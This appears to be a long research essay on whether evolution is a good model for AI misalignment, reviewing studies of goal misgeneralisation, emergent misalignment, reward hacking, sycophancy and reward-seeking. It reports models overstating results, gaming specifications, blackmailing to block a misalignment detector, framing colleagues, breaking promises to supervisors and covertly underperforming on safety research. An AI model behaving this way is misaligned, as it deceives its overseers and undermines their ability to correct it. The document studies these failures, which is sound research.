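Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI development. He replaces it with a story about a designer called Ev, who is clever but not all-knowing. Ev builds humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high inclusive fitness. She gives them a powerful ability to learn and innate rewards, such as a liking for sweetness and a dislike of pain. She tests them in Africa, finds that they do well, and leaves. When she returns in 2025, they are playing video games, taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them, and using contraception.

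Ev is an engineer, so the story avoids the objection that nobody designed humans. It also answers the claim that Pope's different training runs explain everything, because people created their new surroundings through their own discoveries. Byrnes expects a similar problem with any AI system that can keep discovering things unaided. Its developers may choose sensible rewards and test it carefully, but it will then find options they had neither considered nor tested.

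Ev stayed away for 100,000 years, a mistake that developers need not repeat. People who supervise a system closely can tell it what they think of each new option as it comes up. This is easier than it may sound, because people usually know what they want long before they know how to get it. For example, someone with no idea how to make a deadly virus can still be firmly against making one. Byrnes accepts this argument for AI that works alongside people, but doubts it will hold once companies let systems work on their own for long periods. He guesses that the change will take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years.

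Pope's explanation of the human jump seems the better one, and it removes most of the reason to expect a jump in AI that follows the same pattern. Soares's concern still applies in Byrnes's narrower form, and the main question becomes how much human supervision the AI receives. Developers decide that amount, whereas evolution had no such supervision.

### Is AI starting to design learning algorithms?

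AI research by AI is one of Pope's routes to rapid progress, and it would also change which part of AI training corresponds to evolution. If AI systems invented new training methods and each generation passed the best ones to its successors, there would again be a real outer loop, in which learning methods vary, compete and improve over many rounds. AI would then have the role that Byrnes gave to engineers.

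Parts of this loop already exist, though carrying out a known procedure, even very well, is different from inventing a better one. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* that one OpenAI model carried out the later stages of another's training after receiving only loose instructions. Faisal (2026) reports in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that AI systems at Google DeepMind help to design network structures, tune settings, generate training data and find faults in their successors.

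In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) directly tested for Epoch AI whether models could invent a training method. They chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, and gave the problem it addresses to models that had never seen the paper describing it. The models could run experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. GPT-5.6 Sol found a method that achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent.

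A test of one method is limited evidence, but a broader test supports the same conclusion. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) describes 25 research challenges in machine learning. AI agents had 12 hours and powerful processors to design their own experiments, and all five models tested fell short of the target.

Models do better when the goal is a single number. In *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, three models rewrote a program to make a small network learn to recognise images as fast as possible. Claude Fable 5 beat the existing record but also exploited loopholes in the rules. An outer loop that kept whatever scored best would also keep these exploits and pass them to the next generation unless someone noticed.

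Google DeepMind has made two statements about its own progress that are hard to reconcile. "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet" (Decrypt, October 2026) reports that the company had found no significant acceleration in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute, and the company's internal measure of ability had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment. "Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases" (The News International, 2026) reports that on 29 November the laboratory's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in its recent gains.

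The company released four Gemini 4 models in the five weeks between mid-October and mid-November, so the pace may have changed. But AI could speed up releases a good deal without raising the long-term rate at which abilities grow. The October figures deserve more weight for now because they measure AI's effect on progress, not just how much work it does. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs by itself, and Faisal reports that the company intends to keep people overseeing it.

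According to The Decoder, Anthropic also said in June 2026 that no AI system could yet design its own successor without human help, but that one might be able to sooner than most institutions were ready for. It added that between major advances, people were making less than 10% of the decisions about the direction of the work. Those few decisions may matter more than all the others, since they can include what to reward.

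If AI does take over the invention of learning methods, the process will still differ from natural selection, because a company can save every model, experiment and failed idea, whereas evolution kept only genes. For Byrnes, AI systems that build better AI systems would be like early humans breeding cleverer children, which our ancestors never did. He worries most about AI doing what they did instead, which was to build up knowledge with the brains they had. A system that learned to do this could change the world, and its own options, without designing any new algorithms.

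## Do trained AI systems pursue what they were trained on?

Trained AI systems often pursue what earned reward in training, but experiments since 2021 have produced clear exceptions. Some resemble human evolution, which led people to want sweetness and sex rather than descendants. In other cases, developers simply rewarded the wrong thing, and the system learned to pursue it. These cases aren't evidence for the motivation argument, which is about systems that learn to pursue proxies for what was rewarded.

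### An agent that ran past the coin

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In these levels, the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

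Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system's skills carry over to a new situation, but it uses them for a goal that its developers did not reward. Hubinger and colleagues imagined this failure in 2019, using the example of a program rewarded for reaching doors in a maze. If every door in training was red, the program might learn to seek red objects instead of doors.

An agent that runs to the right will hit some coins by accident, so its raw score is misleading. A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that an agent trained in this way got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent that ignored the coin. This small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive.

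Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent was aiming for the wall at the end by making the wall passable. The agent ran straight through in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, so it was running right, not trying to reach the wall. Yet the critic, the part of the system that predicts future reward, gave its highest predictions just before the wall, whether or not a coin was present. The agent had learned two different proxies, running right and reaching the wall, and neither involved the coin.

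Another of their games, in which the agent collected keys but earned reward only for opening chests with them, is closer to the human case. In training, chests outnumbered keys two to one, so picking up every key was a good policy. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to gather all the keys before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless. Keys had been a means to reward, as food is a means to reproduction, and the agent came across them more often than it earned reward. Langosco and colleagues expect training to favour proxies of this kind, and cite Singh and colleagues' work on why limited learners do better with indirect rewards.

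The problem in CoinRun was easy to fix. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it in new levels, and more variation helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that scattering coins over the rightmost fifth of the training levels was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere. The problem was harder to fix in a maze game where a mouse looked for cheese. The agent kept using location as a guide until the cheese's position had varied over quite a large area.

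*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why rare exceptions in training may not be enough to correct a wrongly learned goal. Suppose the cheese is in the usual corner in 999 of 1,000 training mazes. An agent that always goes to that corner gets 99.9 per cent of the available reward, so correcting it would barely raise the average. Minimax-regret training finds the maze where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score and improves its performance there. The paper proves that this method is robust to goal misgeneralisation, while training on the average reward is not robust when the exceptions are rare enough.

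CoinRun matches the evolutionary pattern well. The reward was correct, since an agent that still runs right after the coin moves scores badly. If the reward were at fault, the unwanted behaviour would score well. Langosco and colleagues distinguish these two kinds of failure, which helps in sorting the newer results. CoinRun differs from evolution in that developers who suspect that an agent has learned a proxy can add training levels where the proxy fails, whereas nobody could expose our ancestors to contraception while they were evolving. But developers first have to think of moving the coin, and they are unlikely to think of every equivalent change for a system that people use for thousands of purposes.

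### Bad advice and villains

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce it, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code presented as teaching material.

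*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect in models trained on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first. Training on correct advice about the same subjects did not have this effect. Reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers also led to broader misconduct, even though a reward carries far less information than a written example.

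To find what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues then used a tool that splits a model's internal activity into 2.1 million features, and picked out ten that strongly controlled the misconduct. Turning up one of these, which they call a "toxic persona", made the original model misbehave, and turning it down suppressed misconduct in the fine-tuned models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that such structure exists in a model before the harmful fine-tuning begins. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for the text most closely linked to similar features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

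This case fits neither pattern, because there was no sound objective for a proxy to replace and the flawed examples contained no praise of Nazis. As in CoinRun, though, more than one description fitted the training. "Write flawed code" and "be a malicious character" both accounted for the examples, just as "reach the coin" and "run right" both accounted for the reward. Pretraining on human writing had already given the model malicious characters to imitate, which apparently made it more likely to learn the second description, whereas natural selection had no such characters available.

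In Wang and colleagues' tests, further training on 200 good examples fully suppressed the misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues warn that ordinary tests can miss what remains. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and helpful answers. On plain questions, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time, even when insecure code made up 90 per cent of the mixture. When they told the model to format its answers like a piece of code, the rate was 25 per cent, and it was still 22.3 per cent when only a fifth of the mixture was insecure code. Training on 10,000 good examples afterwards did not remove this effect.

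In another of their experiments, a fifth of the training examples were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The trained model answered well when a user complained of boredom on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. This fits Yudkowsky and Soares's earlier argument that a system with so much room for storage could behave differently in different situations.

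### Cheating that spreads

Developers also reward bad behaviour by accident, for instance when a program passes its automatic tests without solving the problem. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that models which learned such tricks went on to sabotage safety research and fake agreement with their training. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) summarises that study and reproduces its main result with an open model, Llama 3.3.

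In one study, researchers gave a model 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests. The instructions hinted at ways to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests ran. The researchers then put the model in invented workplace situations. In one, it could use blackmail to stop the introduction of a system for detecting misaligned models. In another, it could frame a human colleague for breaking financial rules, which would lead the firm to expand the model's own role. Misconduct rose only in the runs where the model learned to cheat. How far cheating spreads to other misconduct varies between studies. Wang and colleagues found more deception and more sabotage of oversight after reward hacking on real coding tasks, but no broad misalignment.

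Repairing the tests prevented the problem. So did inoculation prompting, which in this case meant adding a short passage to the instructions during training that told the model "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". The model still learned to cheat, but in other situations it behaved about as well as models that had not learned to cheat. Anthropic's researchers had also found this method the most reliable of the remedies they tried.

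Other evidence on inoculation is less favourable. Jose and Stastny mention a replication by Golechha and colleagues that found no measurable benefit. Dubiński and colleagues found that instructions resembling the inoculating ones could later trigger misconduct, even when they meant the opposite. The problem was smaller when they trained the model on its own answers or included its reasoning, which is closer to how developers would use the method.

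Jose and Stastny also tried to instil the idea in advance by training the model on 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model came to speak well of reward hacking and defended that view when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it behaved worse than models that had never seen the documents, scoring between 0.37 and 0.55 on their combined measure of misconduct, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others.

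The cheating came from a flaw in the objective, because the tests rewarded it. Its spread to other behavior is harder to classify. Models trained with and without the inoculating instructions all learned to cheat and were rewarded for it, yet they turned out differently. So reward alone doesn't determine what a model becomes. It also seems to matter whether the rewarded act suggests a bad character. Natural selection has no parallel to this, because a squirrel's genes spread or disappear regardless of any instructions.

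### Flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In a statement quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the update's changes had weakened the influence of its main reward.

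In a supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI systems' flattery of users to a squirrel's urge to hoard nuts. They think training strengthened a crude impulse to flatter, whereas an engineer building a mind by hand might have tried to give it a wish to improve people's lives. The impulse then does harm in some cases, such as when a user is at risk of psychosis.

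Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, trace the problem to the reward instead. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In the idealised case they analyse, training multiplies the probability of each possible answer by a weight that rises with its reward, then rescales the results to add up to one. The share of answers that agree with a mistaken user changes by:

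change in share = Cov(weight ÷ average weight, agreement)

Weighting a model's answers in training has the same form as the first term of the Price equation, with answers in place of organisms and weight in place of fitness. Suppose a model agrees half the time, and agreeing answers have a weight of 1.2 and corrections a weight of 1. The share of agreeing answers rises from 50 to 54.5 per cent. If the model had agreed 1 per cent of the time, the share would rise only to 1.2 per cent, because the answers would vary too little for the weights to have much effect.

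Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above correction. They took questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. Publicly available reward models gave agreement the higher average score on 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. The researchers then had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others, so selecting by reward worked as developers would want on most questions.

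On this evidence, flattery results mostly from a flaw in the training objective. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that models learn to please people rather than help them, but raters rewarded pleasing answers, so a flattering model comes closer to meeting its objective than childless people do to maximizing fitness. The squirrel comparison fits better when a model encourages someone in a crisis, if raters who understood the situation would have scored the answer lower.

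Training on human approval does not explain all sycophancy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), Yao, Parihar and colleagues tested 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. Models that had only been pretrained already leaned towards a wrong answer if the prompt included a claim that it was right. They leaned further if the claim came from a professor than from a stranger who was usually wrong. Giving more weight to the professor is a sensible habit to learn from human text.

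To test whether models give way when challenged, the researchers let a model answer correctly and then replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Pretrained models mostly kept their answers, while every later version gave them up more often. When the user suggested a specific wrong answer, most later versions abandoned firmly held answers almost as readily as doubtful ones. In the Tülu 3 family, the habit was strongest right after fine-tuning on example answers and weakened with training on preferences, so preference training did not start it there.

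### Seeking the reward itself

A model might also learn to aim for reward directly. This is hard to detect because a model that tries to help and one that tries to satisfy its grader act alike whenever the grader rewards helping. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents described OpenAI's automatic grader as preferring one style of code and users as preferring another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If each copy then writes in the style its grader supposedly prefers, the model is following the grader.

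The team applied this method to four saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from one training run without safety training. The tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 coding tests, grew during the run. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership instead, the results changed much less, so the model was not just becoming more responsive to authority.

Another test concerned honesty. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at all costs and leaders who wanted honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping its promise and completing a coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

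| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Training that rewarded cheating had a similar effect. On short programming tasks, it raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5, both open models. Newer commercial models also show signs of the tendency. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of being aware of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model did not write about it.

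The o3 results come from a single run and mostly from short tasks. Jose and Stastny's documents gave a model the intended opinions but made its later conduct worse, so invented documents may change a model's beliefs less deeply than its answers suggest. This matters less when comparing early and late versions, since both got the same documents. Højmark and colleagues also checked whether later versions were better at absorbing the documents, and found that this did not explain the trend.

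Few people aim at fitness, but a reward-seeking model does aim at its score, as if a person had learned about inclusive fitness and made it their guiding purpose. The score is still a proxy for what developers intend, and the two differ wherever grading is poor or absent. More varied training, the remedy for CoinRun, may not work here, because the model could satisfy the grader in every new situation. Varied training also can't reveal whether a model values approval for its own sake or seeks it to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding retraining. That other goal could be a proxy like those in CoinRun.

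Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to increase as developers use more reinforcement learning and models become more aware of their situation. OpenAI reported a different problem in "Covert underperformance on safety research tasks" (November 2026): one of its models underperformed on some safety research without saying so, and this tendency grew during reinforcement learning.

### Does direct evidence replace the analogy?

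*The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that evidence from real models has made the comparison with evolution unnecessary, and uses war casualties as an analogy. Most wars have fewer than a million casualties, which is a reasonable starting point for estimating the toll of a future war. Once a war is under way, relying on that figure would be absurd, because even poor reports from the war itself are more informative. Similarly, evolution may have been a reasonable guide to AI in 2005, but researchers can now train a model and observe what it does in unfamiliar situations.

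One commenter replied, as Garfinkel's critic did, that the worry does not depend on evolution, which only illustrates it. CoinRun is a better illustration in most respects, because its reward is known exactly and anyone can repeat the experiment with the coin in a different place.

Defenders of the analogy can answer that these experiments tested only systems weaker than those the motivation argument is about. Human desires diverged most from reproduction after people gained the power to remake their surroundings, and no model in these studies had comparable power. Dubiński and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up is small-scale and artificial, and Højmark and colleagues note that their tasks differ greatly from long projects such as automated AI research, where failures would matter most. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a superintelligence built by gradient descent would probably pass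 through a stage with many shallow drives and inherit confused goals from it, and good behaviour in present models can't rule that out.

This answer is a good reason to distrust reassuring results, but not to return to the evolution analogy, since humans also differ from the systems at issue and are a single case. Measuring how a tendency changes as training continues is more informative, and has already revealed differences that the analogy could not have predicted. Yao and colleagues found that models in the OLMo 2 family gave way to users' objections more often with each later stage of training, while training on preferences made Tülu 3 do so less often.

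Extrapolating from weaker AI systems to stronger ones will become harder if the stronger ones recognise when they are being tested. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues selected, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 faced a conflict between the grader's preference and the user's. It treated the conflict as a test and wrote the code the user wanted.
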